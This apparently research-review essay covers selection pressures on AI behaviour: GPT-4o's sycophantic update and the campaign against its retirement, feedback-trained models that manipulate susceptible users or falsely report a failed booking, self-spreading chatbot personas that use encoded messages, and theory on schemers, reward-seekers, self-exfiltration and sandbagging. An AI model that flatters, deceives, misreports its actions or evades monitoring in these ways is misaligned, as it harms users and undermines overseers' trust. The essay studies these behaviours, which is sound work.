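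Some states also try to control which institutions are created. Baugus and Bose counted 12 states with "sunrise" reviews, in which supporters of a new regulatory board must justify it before the legislature creates it. With sunset reviews alone, legislators can only choose among boards that already exist.

Independent audits can change what legislators and budget officials reward, though they don't end institutions by themselves. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposed that inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, check whether major regulations have delivered the benefits that officials predicted, starting with a pilot study. If a regulation's renewal depended on these audits, agencies would have a reason to choose rules whose benefits are easy to measure.

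## User demand and the survival of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the default language model for 451 days. Users protested so strongly that the company brought it back within days. OpenAI needed no legislature's approval to withdraw the model, but GPT-4o had acquired defenders, as old government agencies do, and they made it difficult to retire, which OpenAI presumably had not intended.

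Protest is one of several ways in which users' preferences affect which AI behaviour becomes common.

| Route | What varies | What gets copied or kept | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings used in training | A model's replies | The tendency to give replies like the ones users rated well | Users who click thumbs up or down, and developers who decide how much the clicks count |
| Comparison tests before release | Candidate versions of a model | The winning version, which then goes to everyone | Users in the test, and managers who act on the results |
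| Subscriptions | Rival chatbots | Products that earn enough to continue, and features that rivals imitate | Paying customers |
| Protest at a withdrawal | Models that a company wants to retire | A model that the company restores | Users who complain, and managers who give way |

Ratings can change a model a lot even if users' preferences are mild. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its replies. Users like 60% of the flattering replies and 50% of the others, and developers train the next version to imitate the replies that users liked. Flattery then makes up 0.06/(0.06 + 0.45), or about 12%, of the training examples. If every version reproduces the mix in its training examples, flattery reaches 41% of replies after ten rounds and 81% after 20, even though no developer asked for it.

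A comparison test by itself is subset selection, because it can only pick from the candidates that engineers have built. Subscriptions select less precisely, because a customer pays for the whole product and can't reward a single trait.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive acts. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

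OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal, a score used in reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update based on the users' response. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

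Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidates for the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. When some users tried these, they preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results.

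The reporters' sources blamed user feedback more directly than OpenAI did, saying that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. On either account, users' approval helped produce the flattery and then helped get it released.

The most vocal users outside the test, however, hated HH at once, and their complaints helped to end it within days. A person who enjoys one flattering reply may still dislike a chatbot that praises everything, so the same trait can attract both clicks and complaints.

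Some of the flattery remained after the rollback. OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG's flattery stayed because it came in the same model as those gains, much as harmful mutations persist on the t haplotype in mice because they are inherited with genes that spread.

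### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours after paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Altman said that subscribers could keep choosing GPT-4o and that the company would watch how many did before deciding how long to keep it. OpenAI later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and style.

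The protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with it on the social network X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% said the writer depended on it for work or other tasks. Some posts expressed both. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

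Lai also found that appeals to rights were more common in posts that complained about losing a choice (27.7%) than in other posts (14.9%). The share was 51.6% among posts with words like "forced", but there were only 31 of these. Posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. The way OpenAI removed the model may therefore have turned private disappointment into a public campaign. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who minded less had little reason to write.

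Over the following months OpenAI restricted GPT-4o and moved its newer models closer to what the protesters wanted. In September the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. In October he told staff that the safer new version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

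On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and the earlier feedback had "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Campaigners disputed the percentage as a measure of demand, because free users could not select GPT-4o and the system kept switching subscribers to GPT-5. Their objection had some merit, since OpenAI was deciding whether to keep the model based on usage that its own settings affected.

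### Why the second protest failed

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Daily posting peaked around the February retirement, well after the protest that had succeeded. The comparison is imperfect because the hashtag was new in August and many early complaints appeared elsewhere, including on Reddit. Still, the amount of protest does not seem to have decided the outcome.

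By February, most users had also moved to newer models, so OpenAI had less to lose from a protest. Those models were warmer than GPT-5 had been at its launch, and OpenAI gave two weeks' notice this time.

Wu's study suggests that the remaining campaigners wanted more than the model itself. Among posts that made an explicit demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions and 42% for access to GPT-4o. Only about 2% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives. These shares are provisional because GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, classified the posts, and Wu has so far checked only part of its output against a human reader's judgments.

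The campaign was still active in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). In February, about thirty people had held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. A petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures. Another, with 472, asked OpenAI to release the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for non-commercial research. In July, a coalition had asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. QbitAI reported no response from the company.

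Developers could still pay to use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which connects other programs to its models. OpenAI removed the updated version used in ChatGPT from the API in February 2026. It plans to shut down the last two general-purpose versions, from August and November 2024, on 14 January 2027. Both are older than the version the July coalition wanted to save.

Engineers deliberately carried some of GPT-4o's warmth into later models, so the trait has lasted better than the model itself. A company's practices can similarly outlast the company when rivals copy them.

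### Williams and colleagues on the few users who can be manipulated

OpenAI changed several things at once and then stopped, so its experience does not show how far training on approval could go. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained a model on approval from simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round they trained it towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

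The conversations covered four settings, with 28 more specific scenarios and about 128,000 opening situations. The model learned a different harmful habit in each setting:

- In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or use violence.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the drawbacks and made them more likely to go ahead.
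- On political questions, it agreed with users' views, however extreme.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into a susceptible group, whose descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and an independent group that gave better feedback. Even when only 2% of these users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while it behaved appropriately with everyone else.

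Even such a small group can affect training. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by 0.5 with a susceptible user and lowers it by 0.5 with anyone else. A model that gives harmful replies to everyone loses 0.48 on average, so training will eliminate the behaviour. A model that gives them only to the susceptible 2% gains 0.01 on average. This advantage is tiny, but the other 98% of users never see the behaviour, so their ratings don't counteract it.

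The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

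Real users do not come with a description that hints at gullibility, although a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may pick up similar clues. Williams and colleagues argued only that some minority of real users plausibly gives feedback of this kind, and the size of that minority is unclear. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT, both far below 2%. But mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

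### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

Approval from a buyer or voter can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the more popular message. In one version, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

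The table gives the results for that version. The gain is the trained model's share of wins against the untrained model, minus 50%. GPT-4o judged which messages misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Setting | Model | Gain in points | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
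| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The study's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. These best-known figures make the trade-off look neater than it was, because the two numbers in each pair come from different training runs.

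Most of the messages remained honest. Qwen's deceptive sales pitches rose by 40%, which amounts to about four more in a test set of 1,024 products, and its sales gained almost nothing. Llama won more attention on social media with less disinformation. The training clearly changed how often the models deceived, but the audience may have been won over by a more vivid or confident style that came with the deception. Comparing votes for honest and deceptive messages from the same model would help separate the effect of deception from that of style.

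El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This supports the finding that training made the descriptions more appealing, but not the claim that deception caused the gain. The simulated audience saw each pair of messages only once. Real customers can return a product and warn others, voters hear from opponents and journalists, and readers may stop following an account that misled them. These reactions could make deception a losing strategy over time, or they could come too late to affect the signal a developer trains on.

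### Companies as breeders

A critic might say that this is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild. OpenAI decided to train on clicks, decided how much weight to give them, and released HH despite its own experts' doubts.

The comparison correctly places the power with OpenAI, which undid HH in days and eventually retired GPT-4o despite the protests, whereas nobody could remove the P element from the world's fruit flies. But breeders also get traits they did not choose. OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, so its intentions explain why it counted clicks but not why the model became flattering. Universities that count papers get careless research methods in much the same way.

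An AI developer, like a breeder, can remove only the traits it notices. OpenAI noticed HH's flattery because it was ridiculous and reached everybody. It would have had more trouble noticing the problem in a model that misbehaved only with a few susceptible people, especially if that model passed the standard tests.

Competition also affects which signals a company chooses. When Turley said in October 2025 that the new version was not connecting with users, he also wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. A company whose users can leave has a reason to give them what they ask for. That helps explain the temptation, but it doesn't fully excuse the decision, because OpenAI could have accepted slower growth.

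### When users' preferences serve them

Selection by users is often useful. OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a chatbot that gives wrong answers or ignores instructions should lose users. Some people had built their work routines around GPT-4o, and some autistic users relied on it to sort out their emotions and put their thoughts into words.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that attachment research supports reading the campaign as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Lai's figures fit that reading for some posts, but grief does not show that a relationship was harmful, because people also grieve for things that were good for them.

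Other sources give stronger evidence of harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused this, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that assumes users who return daily are satisfied will count some of its worst-off users as satisfied.

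Users' approval is a better guide to manners and convenience than to honesty or long-term welfare, because it depends on what users can judge when they give feedback. They can tell at once whether a reply is rude or a recipe is too long, but they can't see that a booking failed in the background, and it may take them months to find out that encouragement was bad advice.

### Whether GPT-4o needed a wish to survive

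GPT-4o's return can be explained without assuming that the model wanted it. Training had favoured replies that users liked, and many users became attached to the model or came to depend on it. When OpenAI abruptly removed it, users complained, including some paying customers. According to VentureBeat, an OpenAI researcher argued that GPT-4o had catered to people's preferences so well that it shaped their behaviour in ways that resisted its retirement. That argument works just as well if the model was not trying to protect itself and had no aim beyond the next reply, or no aims at all.

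It is less clear that GPT-4o came back because selection favours warm models. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and two other models from ChatGPT on the same day in February 2026 but gave a special explanation only for GPT-4o, which suggests that warmth mattered. But GPT-4o had also been the default for longer than any of its successors or rivals within ChatGPT, so more people had got used to it. A colder model might also have found defenders after 451 days as the default. The warmer personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are better evidence of selection for warmth, because OpenAI said that users' feedback had shaped them.

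Evidence that GPT-4o aimed to survive would have to come from its own behavior. If it had started urging users to campaign when told it would be retired, and stopped once the threat had passed, that would look more like an attempt to survive. Some chatbot personas do ask users to spread their text. But researchers would also need to check who raised the subject first, because a model trained to please will readily agree with a user who already wants to save it.

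## Chatbot personas that users copy and pass on

In August 2025, an OpenAI employee received messages asking for GPT-4o's return. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says many of them were clearly written by GPT-4o. Since that spring, some users had been reporting that ChatGPT had "awakened" as a named persona, a recognizable character that a language model adopts in conversation. These users posted messages on the persona's behalf, including prompts that would make other people's chatbots behave the same way.

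In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, the AI researcher Adele Lopez (2025) called these characters Spiral personas because they kept using spirals as a symbol of self-awareness, growth and unity among AIs. She used "Spiralism" for the loose, quasi-religious ideas that the personas and their users share.

### From an awakening to a project

Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other websites by hand. She found almost no cases of this kind before January 2025, a few over the next few months and a sudden rise at the start of April. She mainly suspects an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. The flattering update of late April came too late to have started the rise. A change on 10 April that let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations also came too late, though users said it helped, and OpenAI may have been testing it beforehand.

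In a typical case, someone talks to GPT-4o at length and then announces that the model has woken up. Some of these users had started with a "seed", a short prompt from the internet that steers a model towards such a persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half of them worked. The user then introduces the persona on Reddit by posting a long statement it has written. The user gradually posts less about their earlier interests, and before long the AI is writing most of the account's posts.

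Some pairs then begin a project, such as a forum, a manifesto, a campaign for AI rights or a new set of seeds. They may also make a "spore", a longer stored description that lets a specific persona reappear in a new conversation or in another company's model. Users sometimes let two personas talk by copying messages between them. In one exchange the chatbots switched to a simple encoding, so the users probably no longer understood the messages they were pasting.

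Lopez first described these projects as a very consistent development, but in a March 2026 article for CivAI she put the figure at about 30% of cases. Most of the personas she followed therefore never reached the stage where users deliberately copy and distribute them, although an ordinary post about an awakening may also give other people the idea.

### What public posts can and cannot show

Lopez found her cases through people's posts about them, so she missed people who kept their personas private and can't estimate how often such a persona leads its user to post. She also interviewed nobody, and she had very few of the full conversations that would show whether the user or the chatbot first brought up consciousness.

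Estimates of how many people are affected are guesses. In September 2025 Lopez had recorded 115 cases and thought the total might be anywhere from about 2,000 to tens of thousands. A commenter pointed out that most people write little online, and that if the same was true of affected users, there could be a million of them. Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, reported that Lopez had recorded about 10,000 cases in 2025, but this looks like her estimate misreported as a count. Lopez assumed in her article that ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, so even 20,000 affected people would be only about one in 9,500 of them.

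She thought the strongest predictors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. But she had no control group, so these traits may make people more susceptible, or they may simply be common in the forums where she looked.

Complete chat logs are better evidence of whether the user or the chatbot led the conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes several users whose conversations turned to AI sentience, "emergence" and rituals. One of them offered articles and friends' accounts as evidence against the chatbot's claims. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger. That is hard to describe as mere agreement with the user. However, the study concerns delusions, and many people with Spiral personas have none.

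### Copied text or a habit of the model

Two users may have similar personas because a text passed from one to the other, or because the same model gave both of them similar replies. The cause affects whether the personas would outlast the model. Suppose GPT-4o starts 100 cases a week by itself, and each case leads to an average of 0.3 more through posts and seeds. Copying then adds about 43 cases to every 100. If OpenAI withdraws the model, the last 100 cases lead to 30 more, then 9, then about 3, and the personas die out. If each case led to an average of 1.1 others, they would keep spreading without GPT-4o.

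Much of the evidence suggests that the model tends to produce Spiralist ideas even when users haven't copied them from each other. CivAI reports that GPT-4o began the vast majority of cases, usually without a seed, and that users need to give it little encouragement. Some users were upset to find that others had "stolen" insights they thought were theirs, which suggests that they had not seen the other posts. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before Spiralism became common.

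A commenter on Lopez's original article compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion transmits little information, because the other protein could already take that shape. Similarly, a seed may only trigger something the model was already prone to do. This is close to Sperber's objection to memes, since the language model would be rebuilding the behavior rather than copying it. Spores are a better example of copying, since they are meant to preserve one persona's name, history and manner.

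Copying seems to have been too weak to keep the number of cases growing. About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting such material after OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. Drawing on a report in The Verge, Brinsa (2026) notes in *A Religion With No Church* that many Spiralist accounts attracted little or no engagement. However, neither observation is a direct count of new cases, and Lopez's impression in September 2025 was that they were still increasing, but more slowly.

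### Friends, parasites or foes

Lopez set out four ways to understand the personas and stressed that more than one could be true.

- As friends, they want much what people want, including company, rights and some continuity between conversations.
- As unplanned parasites, they harm their users and happen to produce text that leads to more such personas, without aiming at this.
- As deliberate parasites, they use people to get what they want, and might stop if they had a better way to get it.
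- As foes, they are preparing for a takeover by recruiting followers, developing secret codes and planting their ideas in the training data of later models.

She thought the behaviour was most likely mostly unplanned parasitism, carried out through human-like personas that were not usually malicious. Biological parasites do not need intentions, and here much of the intention comes from the users. People often want to see an AI "emerge", and when it seems to, they want to show others. Some personas wrote plans for a successor to civilisation, but the plans were silly and made little attempt at realism, which counts against seeing the personas as foes. In the encoded conversation, the personas had agreed on rules against violence.

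Other evidence made her hesitate. In one long transcript, a seed immediately produced a persona that, in her view, manipulated the user into starting a project to spread more seeds. She also doubted that GPT-4o's return had been pure luck. But the transcript did not include what the user had told the chatbot in earlier conversations or custom instructions. And a persona usually can't see how its posts perform, so its failure to change an unsuccessful approach is weak evidence about whether it has a goal.

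The friendly reading rests partly on the term "the Ache", which many personas use for their lack of memory between conversations. Lopez considered the Ache neither a human experience nor a familiar idea from fiction. In *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"*, the pseudonymous blogger Nyx (2026) replied that agreement between witnesses is impressive only if they are independent. Language models learn from largely the same text, and once users had posted about the Ache, later models could learn the word from those posts. Nyx proposed training two otherwise identical models, one with Spiralist text and one without it, and asking both neutral questions about the gap between conversations.

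Nyx also objected that the four readings do not divide the cases well, because in most cases the user and the persona seem to build a flattering story together. And if GPT-4o starts most cases, much of the explanation is the model rather than any persona's aims. Both criticisms seem right. They fit Lopez's preferred reading better than the deliberate readings, but they also weaken the comparison with a parasite that moves from host to host.

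### Whether users' beliefs explain the spread

The commenter nostalgebraist thought the parasite comparison left out the main cause, which is what the users believe. If people believe a conscious being is trapped in a chatbot and needs help, posting its messages is an ordinary, if misguided, act of kindness. Similarly, an account of Christianity that described only a strange kind of text "infecting" its readers, without mentioning what Christians believe, would explain very little.

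Another commenter answered that the process is basically independent of whether the claims are true, because the versions of these AIs that say they are conscious and ask for rights will spread better either way. nostalgebraist replied that this was already a theory about belief, since it assumes that claims of suffering move people, and that nobody could predict which texts will spread without such a theory.

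The two positions are compatible, as they were for the witch trials. Researchers can study how a belief affects copying without deciding whether it is true, but they have to account for people believing it. They could show people the same appeal with and without the claim to consciousness and count how many pass it on. No one appears to have run such an experiment on Spiralist texts.

Lopez agreed that many users act out of altruism and curiosity, but said that a persona can be a parasite even if its host is willing. She thought many users also acted from a sense of their own importance, which the AI had instilled and reinforced. Other commenters thought the AI had more likely reinforced feelings the users already had. Lopez's posts cannot show which view is right, because they mostly begin after the awakening.

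### Douglas on the pattern behind the persona

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas considers what the comparison with parasites would predict. Douglas takes the replicator to be a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and the persona to be only a symptom of it, as a cough is a symptom of a virus.

A persona can therefore be sincere while the pattern that produces it does harm. Suppose one version of a seed produces a persona that expresses distress about being forgotten, and another produces a cheerful one. If users work harder to preserve the distressed persona, its seed will become more common. The distress need not be a trick, and on Douglas's account it might even be real. Judging the persona's character would not show how its text affects the people who copy it.

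Virulence is biologists' term for the harm a parasite does to its host. Douglas expected virulence to depend on how the pattern spreads between hosts.

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Expected harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Months of conversation | Low, and perhaps some benefit |
| Posts that attract other people | Enough time and energy to keep posting | Higher |
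| Text that enters a later model's training data | An upload | Potentially the highest of the routes that use people |
| Messages between AIs | Nothing | Unclear, since no selection limits it |

Suppose a mild persona leads its user to post twice a week for 50 weeks, while an intense one leads its user to post 20 times a week for six weeks, after which the user breaks down or gives up. The intense persona leads to 120 posts and the mild one to 100, so the intense one has the advantage if personas spread through posts. If they spread through long relationships instead, the mild one has more than eight times as long to spread.

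Training data is the slowest of these routes, because the pattern can't spread this way until a new model is trained. But a text may not have to be common for a model to learn from it. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the example of an eye condition that academics invented in 2024 and described in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later told users it was real.

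A commenter objected that the personas do not evolve by natural selection, because companies copy the trained models without errors, which leaves no variants to select from. This is true of the models, but Douglas's replicator is the text, which people and chatbots change as they pass it on. Another commenter made the more serious objection that the behaviour comes from training on users' approval, which taught GPT-4o to produce vaguely spiritual talk for people who liked it. If so, seeds and spores do little to cause it. The cases are concentrated in one model, which supports this explanation.

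### Experiments with self-spreading ideas

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, can pass ideas to each other without a person in between. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested whether an idea could spread this way by making each agent that adopted it persuade others. In one set-up, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers instructed one to spread a belief. In the other, agents met in pairs and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. An idea had to survive up to ten such meetings in a row.

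The researchers had a language model write variations on the instructions, kept those that spread best and repeated the process. Some of the resulting ideas spread through whole chains. Agents that saved an idea in a file they read automatically at startup passed it on 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere.

Some ideas changed as the agents passed them on. In one chain that began with a call for AI rights, the position on rights disappeared, but the request to treat the next AI as real and pass the message on survived, and the agents spread the message just as well as before. The most stable ideas included instructions to copy the text exactly, so selection in this experiment favoured accurate copying as well as persuasion.

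These successes took some effort to produce. The same method failed in a simulated social network, where other posts diluted the message and agents were more suspicious. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that any was very successful.

### Douglas's predictions at the end of 2026

Douglas expected different strains to appear within about a year, each suited to its own way of spreading and its own audience. He said that if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. There are now more varieties, but people designed many of them. *Spiralware*, by the psychiatrist Tom Pollak, surveys commercial chatbots that offer spiritual transformation, including "higher self" guides, copies of gurus and oracles. Companies built these, so they are weak evidence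 that copied personas evolved into separate strains.

Pollak found that free prompts on Reddit still invoke mirrors and flames, as they did in 2025. Users also mix the routes that Douglas expected to separate. For example, one plan in the encoded conversation combined posting on three platforms with testing a prompt on several AI systems. No published survey compares personas by route, so the prediction has not clearly failed, but there is no good evidence for it.

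Douglas also predicted that features which help a persona spread, such as seeking continuity, forming close pairs with users and campaigning for AI rights, would last, while decoration such as spirals would drift. The agents' behaviour partly supports this, since they kept the request to pass the message on but lost the position on rights. But Papadopoulos and colleagues also saw the same imagery return across quite different ideas, with frequent mentions of consciousness, resonance, mirrors and echoes. Douglas had allowed that such imagery might help personas spread. It may equally have returned because the language model that wrote the variations tends to produce it.

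If AI companies began to suppress the personas, he expected subtler ones to appear within months. GPT-5 is a rough test of this prediction, although OpenAI did not design it specifically to counter Spiralism. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that it escalated much less than GPT-4o in simulated conversations. Some users campaigned for GPT-4o and also moved their personas to other companies' chatbots. No study has reported personas that evolved to get past GPT-5's resistance. In the agent experiments, a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, and the researchers could not evolve a version that overcame it.

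His last prediction, which he held less firmly, was that mild and severe cases would continue while those in between became rarer. Nobody has measured this. Pollak believes many experiences are benign and that the severe ones are the extreme end of a much broader range, but writes that nobody has a systematic picture of how people use AI for spiritual purposes. His team is still analysing its own study.

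The experiments give some evidence against Douglas's claim that nothing would select against harm to humans once AIs passed ideas directly to each other. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, because some models refused them. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on a belief about protecting whales but none of the harmful ideologies, while Gemini 3 Flash passed on both kinds. Safety training can therefore limit the spread of harmful ideas between AIs, but how much it does so depends on which models the agents run on.

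## Selection of traits inside AI training

Selection also happens inside a single model during training. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, a language model answers the same question several times and a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each answer. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Those weights also produce the steps leading up to an answer, such as checking sums or guessing what the grader rewards. Anything that tends to come before high scores can therefore gain influence over the model's later behavior, even if it did not help raise them.

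Training can make a habit more common this way even if the model has no representation of the score. For example, a coding model that sometimes tests its programs before submitting them will do so more often if tested programs score better. Another model may get the same results by reward-seeking, which means working out what will score well in training and doing it. A developer can't tell from the scores alone which kind of model the training has produced.

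### Christiano on influence-seeking patterns

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, described a more worrying possibility in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. Machine learning searches through a huge number of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well. Once the search reaches policies that understand the world, some of them may aim to gain influence. These would also score well, because scoring well in training is a good way to gain influence.

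Christiano did not know how often influence-seeking policies would turn up in training. He worried partly because many different goals would give a policy a reason to seek influence, while a much narrower range of goals would match what its developers intended.

His argument gives a reason to think training would not remove influence-seeking, but not that training would favor it over an honest wish to do the task, since both can score well. Which one a developer gets would then depend on which one training reaches more easily and on small differences in their scores.

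### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) proposed a way to compare such possibilities. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside a model that affects the model's actions. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would greatly change the model's actions in many situations. Suppose a coding model cheats on 30% of hard tasks, but on only 5% when researchers disable one pattern. If, after further training, the model cheats on 60% of hard tasks with the pattern and still on 5% without it, the pattern has gained influence.

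In this usage, a pattern is a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to some result. The term is meant to help predict behaviour and doesn't imply feelings or long-term plans, so even a tendency to close every bracket in a program counts as a motivation.

A motivation is fit if acting on it increases the influence of the pattern behind it. To estimate fitness, they draw a graph of causes and effects. In their example, a coding model's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a rating from another model. Higher reward gives the patterns that produced the program more influence once the developer deploys the model, and that influence affects long-run outcomes. Wanting a high number in the training log, for example, is fit only if the model raises the number by earning reward, because editing the log wouldn't affect training.

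Three kinds of motivation are maximally fit in this graph: fitness-seekers, schemers and well-balanced mixtures of narrower drives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call kludges. Fitness-seekers pursue influence in deployment or a close cause of it, such as reward. Schemers pursue something their influence could bring about later. The table separates two kinds of fitness-seeker because only one of them wants influence.

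| Motivation | What it pursues | Does it involve wanting influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | A high score | No, influence is a side effect |
| Influence-seeker | Its own influence in deployment | Yes, for its own sake |
| Schemer | A later result, such as more paperclips in the world | Yes, as a means |
| Kludge | Many narrow things, such as passing tests or pleasing a rater | Usually not |

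A developer could tell a reward-seeker from an influence-seeker with what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test. The developer credibly offers the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even if it knows that the developer will then try to train the tendency away, but an influence-seeker turns it down to avoid being found out.

Schemers can lose fitness by pursuing their goals in other ways. A schemer that copies its weights to an outside computer, or deliberately does poor safety research, risks being caught and retrained. Schemers may also have trouble telling a real opportunity from a trap.

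What the developers wanted is usually a little less fit than any of these, because graders make mistakes. If a test is wrong, a model that follows the developers' intentions fails it, while a reward-seeker writes whatever passes. Developers can fix the test, or they can use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that passing the test is all they want, so that exploiting it counts as following instructions. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warned that inoculation prompting might strengthen reward-seeking, and that researchers cannot yet predict whether it will.

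Mallen and Shlegeris do not claim that training will produce a maximally fit motivation. *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, where Shlegeris works, also calls it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

### Why habits from before RL matter

RL starts from a model that has already learned to imitate an enormous amount of human text and, usually, a smaller set of example answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how a behaviour will spread from there with the equation

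dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and L is its log-odds, the logarithm of π/(1 − π). The advantage g is how many standard deviations the behaviour's scores are above those of the alternatives, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method.

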